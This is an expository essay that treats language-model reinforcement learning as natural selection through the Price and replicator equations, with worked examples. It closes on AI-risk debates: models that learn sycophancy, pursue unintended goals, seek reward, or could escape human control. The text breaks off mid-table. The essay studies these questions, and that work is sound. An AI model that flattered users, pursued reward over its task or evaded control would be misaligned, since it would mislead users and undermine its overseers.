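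Gardner answered that Cruyff's remark is what a child learning football needs to know, because it states the aim of the game. He thinks the equation defines selection and does not predict its results. His main example is a long dispute over how to explain altruism. Some biologists favoured kin selection, in which helpers benefit relatives who share their genes, and others favoured group selection, in which groups with more helpers do better. One can divide the covariance of fitness and trait into the effects of an individual's own trait and its partners' traits, or into a part between groups and a part within them. Both divisions add up to the same total, so Gardner concludes that the two theories describe the same process.

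Van Veelen rejects this use of the equation in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*. He objects that it means taking regression coefficients from statistics and then treating every model as linear, even models that are not.

Gardner's definition covers differences between any two collections, including collections in different places. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, points out that demographers use the same algebra to compare death rates in two populations, neither of which has to descend from the other. One term gives the part of the difference due to the populations' age distributions, and the other gives the part due to death rates at each age.

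### What a fitted slope means

Price also wrote the selection term as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait. This slope describes how fitness and the trait vary together, which may not be the effect of one more unit of the trait on fitness.

A simulation by van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, shows how the regression slope in the Price equation can mislead. He took 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A parent with trait z had 1 + z² offspring on average. A straight line fitted to these data had a slope of 0.984, although the true formula has no linear term. A curve with linear and squared terms gave coefficients of 0.040 and 0.944, close to the true values of 0 and 1. The equations based on the line and the curve both gave the exact change in the mean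 trait. Van Veelen proves that every statistical model of fitness with a constant and a linear term has an equally exact Price-like equation, so exactness is no reason to prefer one of these equations over another.

The slope also depends on which parents are present. With the same rule for offspring, it would be about 0.5 if the parents' traits ranged evenly from 0 to 0.5, and about 1.5 if they ranged from 0.5 to 1. Van Veelen regards such variation as a sign that the statistical model is wrong. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price made a related complaint in 1973, when he told the biologist W. D. Hamilton that the equation was less useful than he had thought because it did not distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population.

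Gardner replies that the equation doesn't assume a straight-line relationship. The slope of the fitted line times the variance gives the effect of selection on the mean, however badly the line fits individual parents. This is correct, but it justifies using the slope only to summarize one population over one step, not to predict what would happen in another population.

Hamilton's rule for the evolution of altruism shows why the difference matters. Under this rule, helping spreads if rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the partner and r is their genetic relatedness. Suppose the cost is 1, the benefit is 3 and relatedness is 0.5. Regressing fitness on an individual's own tendency to help gives a slope of 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. The positive slope correctly indicates that helping spreads, but it also suggests that helping benefits the helper, when it lowers the helper's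 fitness by 1. If relatedness fell to 0.2, the slope would be −0.4 with the same cost and benefit.

Biologists avoid this mistake by adding the partner's trait to the regression, which separates the benefit b from the cost c. Van Veelen argues that consistency requires a further term if the benefit depends on whether both partners help. Without that term, Hamilton's rule still gives the right direction of change, but its b and c vary with the population. His method yields parameters that describe the interaction meaningfully, but it still does not turn the equation into a forecast. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on his work, notes that one must still specify the outcome of selection in advance.

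### When the terms describe causes

Frank's 2026 paper derives the Price equation from the product rule. A mean is a sum of shares times trait values, and both may change. With Δq for the change in a type's share and q′ for its new share,

change in mean = Σ Δq × z + Σ q′ × Δz

The first term uses the old trait values and the second uses the new shares. One could equally use the new trait values in the first term and the old shares in the second. In the earlier example of insects 10, 30 and 20 millimetres long, the mean rose by 8 millimetres when the offspring of type C were 4 millimetres shorter than their parents. The two versions divide that rise differently:

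| | Selection | Transmission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old traits, new shares | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| New traits, old shares | 8.4 | −0.4 | 8 |

(Type A leaves no offspring, so its length counts as unchanged.) The second version is also in use, in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, which takes the covariance between parents' fitness and their offspring's traits. How much of the 8 millimetres selection caused therefore depends on what one holds constant. Frank concludes that the algebra has no causal meaning by itself. It gains causal meaning when someone interprets the coefficients as effects and chooses a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

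Otsuka and Okasha examined when the Price equation can be interpreted causally. According to Frank, they based their interpretation on Judea Pearl's methods, which distinguish observing a value from setting it by intervention. The distinction matters whenever a trait and fitness have a common cause. Suppose genes and food each make an animal one centimetre taller or shorter, but only food affects how many offspring it has. The four combinations of genes and food are equally common, and offspring inherit their parent's genes but get their food by chance.

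| Genes | Food | Height relative to average | Relative fitness | Offspring's average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | Good | +2 | 4/3 | +1 |
| Short | Good | 0 | 4/3 | −1 |
| Tall | Poor | 0 | 2/3 | +1 |
| Short | Poor | −2 | 2/3 | −1 |

The covariance of fitness and height is 1/3, so the selection term is positive. The transmission term of −1/3 cancels it, so average height does not change. The equation is exact even though making an animal taller would not give it more offspring.

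Animal breeders predict the response to selection by multiplying the covariance by heritability, the fraction of the variance in a trait that is due to inherited differences. Heritability here is one half, so they would forecast a rise of 1/6 of a centimetre. Queller derives the breeders' formula from the Price equation by adding the assumption that genes are connected with fitness only through a linear effect of the trait. This assumption is empirical, and the forecast would fail because the assumption is false in this example.

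REINFORCE satisfies a causal condition of this kind because, for a given prompt, it draws a response at random from the policy, much as an experimenter assigns treatments at random. No hidden circumstance can therefore influence both the choice of response and the reward, so the covariance of reward and score gives the effect of a small change in the parameters on the average reward. The covariance of reward with a trait such as length need not give that trait's effect on reward, because the two may merely be correlated.

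Frank also compares natural selection to backpropagation, which uses the chain rule to calculate how each parameter of a neural network affects its error. He suggests that reproductive success assigns credit to genes in a similar way. But backpropagation calculates each parameter's effect from the known structure of the network, while selection can spread a gene that contributes nothing to success if its carriers happen to have other genes that do.

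### Why the equation cannot be repeated

A model is dynamically sufficient if the information it uses about the present is enough to calculate the same information for every later step. The Price equation is not dynamically sufficient, because it gives the next mean from the current covariance and transmission terms but doesn't give the next values of those two terms. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* makes this point about a trait of songs that people learn from one another, noting that the covariances may be different in the next cultural generation.

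Two populations can have the same change in mean trait value in one generation and different changes in the next. In the first population, types with trait values of 0, 1 and 2 have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and leave 1, 2 and 4 offspring each. In the second, types with trait values of 0 and 1 have shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and leave 1 and 6 offspring each. All offspring have the same trait value as their parents.

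| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Mean trait at the start | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Covariance with relative fitness | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean trait after one step | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| New covariance | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Mean trait after two steps | 1.29 | 0.96 |

The mean and the covariance alone were not enough to predict the difference. Another Price equation could be written for the covariance, but it would need further averages, and those would need equations of their own. An additional assumption can end the chain. In the earlier example of a normally distributed parameter with fitness proportional to exp(3θ), the variance never changes, so the mean rises by 0.12 in every generation. The replicator equation is dynamically sufficient because it follows every type's share and requires a rule for each type's fitness.

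In his 2012 review, Frank defends the Price equation by observing that ordinary population genetics models can follow many generations only because they include more assumptions. The Price equation could do the same if those assumptions were added. The criticism therefore applies to using the equation without a model, not to the equation's accuracy.

Van Veelen adds that people often confuse dynamic insufficiency with a badly chosen regression. If a slope changes along with the population, the statistical model of fitness is wrong. Dynamic insufficiency means instead that information is missing. For example, a correct formula might show how an animal's fitness depends on its own trait and its partner's, but not which animals will be partners in the next generation.

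### Supervised learning in covariance form

The covariance form of a policy gradient also fits training without trial and error, such as supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples supplied in advance. Language models learn from existing text this way before reinforcement learning begins.

Let p(a) be the probability of action a in the examples, π(a) its probability under the policy and s(a) the score function. Training raises the average log-likelihood, L = Σ p(a) ln π(a). Since the examples do not depend on the parameters,

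∇L = Σ p(a) s(a) = Σ π(a) × [p(a)/π(a)] × s(a) = E[(p/π) s]

The average is over the policy's own probabilities, under which the score has a mean of zero. Hence

∇L = Cov(p/π, s)

This requires the policy to give every action some probability, since otherwise the ratio may be undefined.

The ratio p/π even has the properties of relative fitness. It is never negative, and its average under π is one. If π were the shares of types in one generation and p their shares in the next, it would be exactly what Gardner calls fitness. Suppose the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and in the examples these are reversed:

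| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, π | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Examples, p | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| "Fitness", p/π | 1/7 | 1 | 7 |
| Gradient for the action's logit, p − π | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

As a check, the covariance for the logit of A is

0.7 × 1/7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 × (−0.7) + 0.1 × 7 × (−0.7) = −0.6

The policy has not tried any of these actions or received any reward. A "fitness" of 7 means only that C is seven times as common in the examples as in the policy. The replicator equation can also describe imitation. With p/π as fitness, it changes each probability at the rate p − π, and the natural gradient of L gives the same rate.

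The gradient of any smooth function G of the policy's probabilities is also a covariance. If g(a) is the rate at which G changes with π(a), the chain rule gives ∇G = Cov(g, s). For example, training a policy to maximize the entropy of its responses requires no rewards or examples, but the update is still a covariance, with −ln π in place of reward. An update's covariance form is therefore not evidence that the process is selection.

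### Fixing fitness in advance

A claim about covariance becomes informative if something other than the outcome determines fitness. Farzulla (2026), in *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, warns that it is circular to say something lasted because of its "fitness" if one assigned that fitness after seeing that it lasted. He recommends stating the competing units, the components of fitness and the rule of change before comparing what happens to the units.

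Rewards can meet this condition. In the three-action example, C earns 2 whether the policy chooses it with probability 0.1 or 0.7, and whether or not training makes it more common. We can then test the hypothesis that reward acts as a growth rate. It fails for REINFORCE, which in the earlier example shortened the average response even though longer responses tended to earn more. If we calculated fitness after the update, as Soubki and colleagues did, the Price equation would hold whether or not the hypothesis was true. Wang and colleagues measured the covariance with reward before training, so their forecasts could fail.

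## Which features of training and of evolution do the equations leave out?

In the replicator equation, types affect one another only by competing for shares of a fixed total. A language model's responses also affect one another through the parameters they share. The equation has no term for new types, and it treats inheritance as exact copying, which doesn't describe genomes or network weights well. It also assumes smaller and less noisy steps than most training programs take.

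### Responses that share parameters

Suppose actions A, B and C have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, −1 and 4. The average reward is 0.2, so the advantages are −0.2, −1.2 and 3.8. Under the replicator equation these are the growth rates, so B, the worst action, shrinks fastest.

Now suppose the policy has a single parameter, which raises B and C together and keeps B twice as common as C. The score function is −0.3 for A and 0.7 for both B and C, and its covariance with reward is

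0.2 × (−1) × 0.7 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.7 = 0.14

The ordinary gradient moves the parameter at this rate. The natural gradient divides it by the variance of the score, 0.21, which gives 0.667. Each action grows at its score times the parameter's rate:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, replicator equation | −0.2 | −1.2 | 3.8 |
| Growth rate, ordinary gradient | −0.042 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Growth rate, natural gradient | −0.2 | 0.467 | 0.467 |

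B's probability grows under both gradients, although B has a lower reward than any other action. The natural gradient is the best fit to the replicator equation that this policy allows, but it accounts for only 5 per cent of the variance in the growth rates that selection would produce. With more training, the parameter keeps rising, B's probability approaches two thirds and the average reward approaches 0.67, whereas selection would leave only C, with an average reward of 4.

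In effect, B and C have become one type with an average reward of 0.67. If B were more than four times as common as C, the pair's average reward would be lower than A's, and training would make C rarer even though it is the best action.

For any policy, the growth rate of action a under the ordinary gradient is

Σ π(b) × (R(b) − J) × s(a)·s(b)

The sum runs over all actions b, and s(a)·s(b) is found by multiplying the two score functions entry by entry and adding the products. This dot product is large and positive if the same parameter changes make both actions more likely. In the example, B's own reward contributes −0.12 to B's growth rate, C's reward contributes 0.19 and A's contributes 0.03.

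Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) derive a similar sum for GRPO in *Token Hidden Reward*. Training on each token in a sampled response raises or lowers the probability of the right responses, by an amount that depends on how similar the model's internal states and prediction errors are at that token and at the tokens of the right responses. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, right and wrong responses both contained both kinds of token, so penalising a wrong answer can also make a right one less likely. Most tokens had almost no effect, and training on only the influential ones worked about as well as training on all of them.

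Responses to different prompts also share parameters. If each prompt had its own replicator equation, training would not change the responses to prompts outside the training set. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that departs from this independence as far as possible. They first taught a small language model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After this training, the model chose each character about half the time.

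They then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A only. The model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A, and fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions labelled B. Selection took place among characters rather than among the answers to each prompt. The experiment shows that such side effects can be total, but not how large they usually are, because Barzdukas and colleagues designed the characters to link the two kinds of question.

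### Can training produce a response the model never gave?

Under the replicator equation, a type whose share of the population is zero stays at zero. Rad and colleagues find the same limit in their law for GRPO, under which a model learns nothing on a prompt if its probability of a right answer is zero. They conclude that reinforcement learning can sharpen and reweight the lines of reasoning a model already has, but cannot reliably take it beyond them.

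Strictly, the barrier never applies, because a softmax gives every response a positive probability. In practice that probability can be too small to matter. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, would appear about six times in 10⁶¹ attempts. If every response in a group fails, each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. For the prompt to contribute, a right answer has to be likely enough to turn up in some of the groups sampled.

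*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured this with small language models trained from scratch on text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but after it has failed twice, it is better to try a hammer. The researchers tested nine such rules and varied how often the original training games showed the switch. When one in 23 of the relevant decisions showed it, the models learned to switch in nine of ten runs with small groups. When one in 232 or fewer did, the models learned in none of 90 runs, and reinforcement learning reduced the switch's already small probability by between a quarter and a half.

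The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning it, and with about 80, a nine in ten chance. For an even chance, a response that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would need about 4,400 groups of eight. Longer training can provide enough groups. With four or eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, whereas none had learned it with the original budget.

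Experiments on larger models also show a threshold. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which began with about a 3.5 per cent chance of producing it, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned. Qwen3-1.7B, which began at about 0.5 per cent, never learned. The two models also differ in size, but models first trained to avoid the quotation also failed to learn it.

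*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on physics problems in which a familiar formula stops applying. Qwen3-8B learned all ten kinds of problem it had already solved in more than 10 per cent of attempts, but only 6 of the 32 it had solved in fewer than 0.5 per cent. Unlike in the puzzle experiment, more training did not move the limit. One reason may be that many of the rare successes were coincidences. When the researchers changed the numbers in the problem, only about half of those solutions still gave the right answer, so rewarding them would not always have reinforced a sound method.

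Several studies support the view that training mostly reweights. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 256 attempts at each problem in three mathematics tests. On average, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved at least once by 0.5 percentage points. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that, with a fixed number of attempts, more questions lost a right answer after training than gained one. Neither result shows that an answer had a probability of zero. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving an answer on each attempt, there is a 77 per cent chance that it won't give that answer in 256 attempts.

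*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed token probabilities most at the start of a response, where it favoured opening phrases that the original model already used. When the researchers made the original Qwen3-14B begin with such a phrase, reinforcement learning added little to its accuracy.

There are three ways past the barrier, none of which the replicator equation includes. The first is to bring in examples from outside. Cai and colleagues had a stronger model write solutions to about 20 hard problems in each of three rounds, trained the original models on those solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Imitation introduced the new solutions, and selection then made them common. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models.

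Partial credit can also help a model learn answers it almost never produces at first. Suppose a right answer consists of ten tokens, and the model independently gets each one right with probability 0.1. The whole answer appears on average once in ten billion attempts. But if the reward counts right tokens, 57 per cent of groups of eight responses include at least one with the right token at any given position, so training can raise all ten probabilities at once. When each reaches 0.9, the whole answer appears in 35 per cent of attempts. Clay and colleagues tested rewards of this kind, including one based on how many edits separate a response from the target. They report that training with a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can produce behaviour that had a negligible probability at the start.

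The last feature the equations leave out is shared parameters. In one run of the puzzle experiment, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other rules to change tools after repeated failure. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) offers evidence that larger models also contain useful features they don't yet use. The paper identified internal features that a trained model relied on. Strengthening the same features in the original model, without further training, improved its performance, including on tasks that had not been used to find the features.

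Whether Rad and colleagues are right therefore depends on what counts as a type. If each complete response is a type, training can make a response common even if the model never sampled it. If types are broader skills, such as changing tools after a failure, most of the evidence fits their claim, except where partial credit or outside examples supply the missing steps.

### What evolution and training pass on

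In evolution, parents pass their genomes to their offspring. When one type succeeds, its rivals become a smaller share of the population but keep their own genomes. In training, a response's only "offspring" is a rise in its probability, and it has no genome of its own. The same weights produce it and its rivals, so rewarding one response changes the weights that produce all the others.

Mutation and recombination supply a population with new variants even when selection favours none of the existing ones. Grimmer illustrates why this matters with a maze where fitness is the same throughout the corridors, zero at the walls and higher beyond the exit. Mutation still spreads the population along the corridors, selection removes the individuals that hit the walls, and some descendants eventually reach the exit. In GRPO, a prompt on which every response fails similarly gives every response the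 same reward, but the advantages are then all zero, so the prompt does not change the policy. The policy's responses to that prompt can change only through updates from other prompts.

Training has a counterpart to recombination. In the ten-token example, one response may contain the right first token and another the right second token, and the update makes the combination more likely even though neither response contained both. Sexual reproduction can bring together useful mutations from different parents. In the asexual populations that Grimmer studies, lineages with different useful mutations can only compete. Recombination also breaks up successful combinations, while a language model can keep one together because the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it.

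Chance also works differently in training and in evolution. Biologists often describe genetic drift with the Wright-Fisher model, in which each generation is a random sample from the one before. If type C makes up a tenth of a population and the next generation has eight members, C disappears with probability 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, even without selection. It can then return only by mutation.

A group of eight sampled responses omits action C just as often, but C does not become extinct. If the group contains six As and two Bs in the original three-action example, with the same probabilities and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the average reward is 0.25. With a learning rate of 1 and no division by the standard deviation, the update lowers the logit of A by about 0.19, raises that of B by the same amount and leaves that of C unchanged. The probability of C rises from 0.1 to about 0.11 because A, the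 most common action, becomes less probable.

Rad and colleagues compare the randomness of sampling in GRPO to genetic drift. With G responses to each prompt, the random part of an update is proportional to the learning rate divided by √G, so quadrupling G halves it. They give the probabilities the same noise as in the Wright-Fisher model. But GRPO adds the noise to the logits, and for a policy with two answers and one logit, a small change in the logit changes an answer's probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. If rewards are pure noise and the learning rate is 1, an answer with probability 0.01 therefore fluctuates only about a hundredth as much as a type with that share in a population of G. Drift in GRPO stops when all responses in a group earn the same reward, whereas types with equal fitness in a finite population without mutation keep drifting until only one remains.

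### Reused samples, clipping, Adam and large steps

The derivations of REINFORCE and the replicator equation assume that responses come from the current policy and that steps are small. Common training methods violate both assumptions.

Sampling responses takes a lot of computation, so programs often make several updates from one batch. Deng and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 256 prompts and made 32 updates from them. All but the first update used responses from an out-of-date policy. In the original three-action example, one exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13. The new score function, averaged over the old probabilities, is about (0.09, −0.06, −0.03) instead of zero. Programs correct for this by multiplying each response's contribution by its new probability divided by its old one. In the example, these ratios are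 0.87 for A, 1.29 for B and 1.35 for C.

Clipping limits the correction. In the version that Deng and colleagues used, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. If each action is a single token, B and C have both passed the upper limit after the first step, and only A still contributes. With the advantages from the original batch, the second update to the logits is

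| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | −0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| With clipping | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Clipping makes the update smaller and also reverses the order of B and C, although C has the larger advantage. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping does not affect the main part of the change if steps are small compared with the limits. Clipping has no effect if the program makes only one update per batch, as in the work of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, because every ratio is then exactly 1.

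Rare tokens reach the upper limit more easily than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to exceed one. If a token's probability starts at 0.001 and grows by 20 per cent per batch, it needs 35 batches to reach one half, however large the token's advantage.

This asymmetry may help to explain why, as Clay and colleagues report, random rewards can improve a model's performance when the prompts cover a narrow subject in which it already tends to answer correctly, and can damage its abilities when the prompts are broad. The result is odd because random rewards have zero covariance with the score function, so the average update should be zero. Clay and colleagues suggest that common responses receive more rewards by chance. But common responses also receive more below-average rewards, and the two effects cancel on average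 once the program subtracts the group average. The change must come from drift or from a departure from the equations, such as clipping.

Adam makes the size of a step largely independent of the size of the covariance. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first update, the result is close to the gradient's sign. The gradient (−0.28, 0.12, 0.16) becomes a step proportional to (−1, 1, 1), so B and C grow at the same rate although C earns twice the reward. On later updates, Adam also carries over part of the earlier gradients, which is the momentum that Grimmer had to remove. With the common setting of 0.9, the running average loses a tenth of its value at each step, so if the gradient suddenly fell to zero, the parameters would still move about as far as in nine more ordinary steps.

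Large steps can turn a temporary absence from a sample into a near-permanent loss. In the group with six As and two Bs, a learning rate of 1 raised the probability of C to 0.11. A learning rate of 10 lowers it to 0.07, because B gains so much that it takes probability from C as well as A. With a learning rate of 100, C falls to about four in a billion. The advantages are identical in all three cases, so they do not by themselves determine whether C becomes more or less likely.

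How much these departures matter depends on the prediction. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied the learning rate, the optimiser, the version of GRPO and other parts of their method across 910 runs. These changes raised or lowered the number of successful groups a run needed, but the expected number of such groups still predicted which runs would learn.

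## What do the equations support in arguments about AI risk that cite evolution?

The equations support a premise that pessimists and their critics share, which is that training tends to amplify whatever correlates with reward in the sampled behaviour. The two sides disagree about what kind of system this produces and how it will act in situations it has never encountered. The equations favour neither side, because a covariance with reward isn't enough to answer either question.

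### The argument from human evolution

The best-known recent version of the pessimistic argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a critical essay, the book argues that evolution optimised humans purely for reproductive success, yet people happily use condoms, so there is little reason to expect that training a language model will give it the goals its developers intended. Hubinger and colleagues used human evolution to illustrate a similar risk in 2019.

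In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, the pessimist explains that he returns to human evolution so often because it is the only known case of an optimisation process producing a general intelligence. The pessimist grants that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but doesn't think the differences affect the conclusion.

This argument combines a historical claim with a comparison. The historical claim is that selection for reproductive success produced creatures that want other things. If that is true, this single counterexample is enough to refute the rule that selection for something always produces a system that aims at it, and no mathematics is needed.

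Some arguments about AI risk hold that training resembles natural selection closely enough that models, like humans, could end up with goals other than the one they were selected for. The shared equations do not establish this, because they describe only how shares, averages and parameters change and have no variable for what an organism or a model wants. The Price equation would hold just as exactly if people cared only about their number of descendants.

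### What is the counterpart of training?

Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, replies that the human case depended on a mechanism that AI training lacks. Natural selection changed genomes, and each genome built a brain that learned for itself. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genome only once. He argues that most animals lose everything they learned when they die. Once human culture preserved even a ten-thousandth of what each person learned, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through genes.

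Pope uses this to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. Some writers expect a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, in which a system's abilities jump and the methods for controlling it stop working. AI developers don't spread their computing power over billions of learners and then delete them, so Pope sees no reason to expect a jump from the same cause. Rapid progress could still come from other sources, such as AI systems that do AI research.

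Pope's argument about goals is similar. In the pessimistic argument, ancestral and modern humans are one trained system in two environments. But each person learns from their own experiences and rewards, so Pope regards the two groups as separate training runs. A difference between them is weak evidence of how a single trained system will respond to unfamiliar inputs.

Yudkowsky has also cited the human taste for ice cream as an unintended result of evolution. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope answers that the ancestral environment had no ice cream, so natural selection could not act against a desire for it. Developers, by contrast, can directly penalise unwanted behaviour in an AI system.

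The mathematics supports the first half of this answer, because behaviour that never occurs contributes nothing to a covariance. But the same is true of training, where developers can penalise only behaviour that appears in the samples and must rely on the effect spreading to other situations. How far it spreads depends on the parameters that different responses share. A pessimist can reply that the most important situations, such as a real opportunity to escape human control, are too dangerous to include in training.

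Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and drew several replies. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of the essay misleading about evolutionary history, particularly the claim that animals' learning is lost when they die. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's conclusion that we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress once we understand the mechanism behind the human case and see that AI lacks it. The reply argues that this standard would require us to discard most arguments from past cases.

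A contributor to the forum discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent* suggested that gradient descent is more like the brain's learning rules than like natural selection, which produced those rules. The researcher Steven Byrnes broadly agreed that evolution mostly produces an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. *Two notions of a goal* adds that humans are born with very few goals, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback.

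If that is the right comparison, a person's upbringing is better evidence about AI than the history of the species. But the pessimist's concern remains. According to *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who sets up the first humans and then goes away for 100,000 years. Whether AI developers are in a similar position depends on how closely they watch their systems and how often they correct them.

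The covariance form gives no reason to prefer one of these comparisons over another, because it fits both the evolution of genes and, in Loewenstein and Seung's theory, learning in the brain. The Price equation can even cover both levels at once, since its transmission term can include any change within an individual's lifetime.

The closest match to the evolution of genomes would be a laboratory that trained a model with each of many learning procedures and kept the procedures that gave the best results. Researchers have experimented with such two-level searches. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power in total to tune GPT-4's design and training as it used for the final training run, whereas in evolution nearly all the learning took place within individual lifetimes. These claims concern how models are trained and how much computing power is used, which can't be derived from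 the equations.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares gradient descent to breeding, where someone chooses what to select for. A breeder can inspect each generation and change the criteria, as a developer can. The Price equation, however, treats selective breeding and natural selection identically, because relative fitness depends only on how many offspring each animal leaves compared with the others, whether or not anyone intended the result.

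### Traits that accompany reward

Selective breeding has side effects too. Soubki and colleagues cite the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who began in 1959 to breed silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. (Their other example, the long tail of the male widowbird, is less convincing. They present it as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it, but in the experiment they cite, males whose tails had extra feathers glued on were more successful at mating.)

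The equations contribute most to the debate by showing that a trait that accompanies reward tends to spread, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. For example, Soubki and colleagues' models were rewarded only for correct answers but learned to follow users' wrong suggestions.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the same point with a simple case. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its environment. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

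To put numbers on this, imagine a maze with two doors, which the agent chooses with equal probability. One leads to a red exit and earns 1, and the other leads nowhere and earns 0. Let one trait be 1 if the agent reaches the exit, and another be 1 if it reaches something red. Each has a covariance with reward of

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The two traits have the same value for every choice the agent can make, so no statistic calculated from its choices can separate them.

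A developer can separate them by changing the mazes. Suppose that in a tenth of the mazes the exit is blue and the other door leads to a red object that earns nothing. Within those mazes, reaching red has a covariance of −0.25 with reward. Averaged over all the mazes, the covariances are

reaching the exit: 0.25

reaching red: 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.2

With the extra mazes, an agent that always goes to the exit earns 1 on average, and one that always goes to red earns 0.9. Natural selection cannot add such mazes on purpose, so this supports Pope's claim that developers have more control. But the developer has to think of the blue exit first, and reaching red still has a strongly positive covariance with reward, so the extra mazes reduce the problem without removing it.

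Soubki and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the unwanted trait. If the penalty is λ for each unit of a trait z, the new covariance is

Cov(R − λz, z) = Cov(R, z) − λ Var(z)

The covariance between the trait z and the penalized reward R − λz is zero when λ equals Cov(R, z) divided by Var(z). In the earlier example of responses that were 10, 30 and 20 words long, the covariance of length with reward was 4 and the variance of length was 65, so a penalty of about 0.06 per word would stop the mean length from rising under the natural gradient with one logit per response. The developer would have to recalculate the penalty as the policy changed. The method also requires a score for the trait on every response, and the motive behind a response is harder to score than its length.

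### Motives that produce the same behaviour

Turner mainly asks whether reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He argues that policy-gradient training is unlikely to produce one, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, those computations concern rubbish and bins. Reward would strengthen thoughts about reward only if those thoughts had already helped to guide the robot's actions.

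Turner also cites evolution, but he disputes a different claim than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He argues that we can't conclude that a system selected for high reward will pursue reward, because humans were selected for reproductive success and don't primarily pursue that. The two uses of evolution are compatible, since a system could fail to care about reward and still have goals that its developers didn't intend.

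The REINFORCE formula supports part of Turner's case. Reward appears in it only as a number that multiplies the score function, and the derivation doesn't require the model to represent reward or aim at it. The formula alone therefore doesn't show that a trained model will seek reward, but it doesn't rule that out either. If a model reaches a good answer by working out what the grader will score highly, the update strengthens that reasoning along with the answer. Turner acknowledged that he had not analysed pretrained language models. Their pretraining text discusses rewards and graders, so they may already reason about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and the updates could strengthen that reasoning.

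The argument also depends on the algorithm. Turner describes value iteration, which calculates the long-term reward available from every situation and then chooses actions to maximise it. Under the right conditions, this method provably reaches a policy that maximises reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The covariance derived for REINFORCE does not apply to methods that plan as value iteration does.

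Even within policy-gradient methods, reward can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same responses. Suppose that on each attempt a model acts on one of three motives. One leads to useless answers. The other two, a desire to finish the task and a desire to obtain reward, lead to the same correct answers. If each motive had its own logit, the equations would give these results:

| | Neither | Finish the task | Obtain reward |
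|---|---|---|---|
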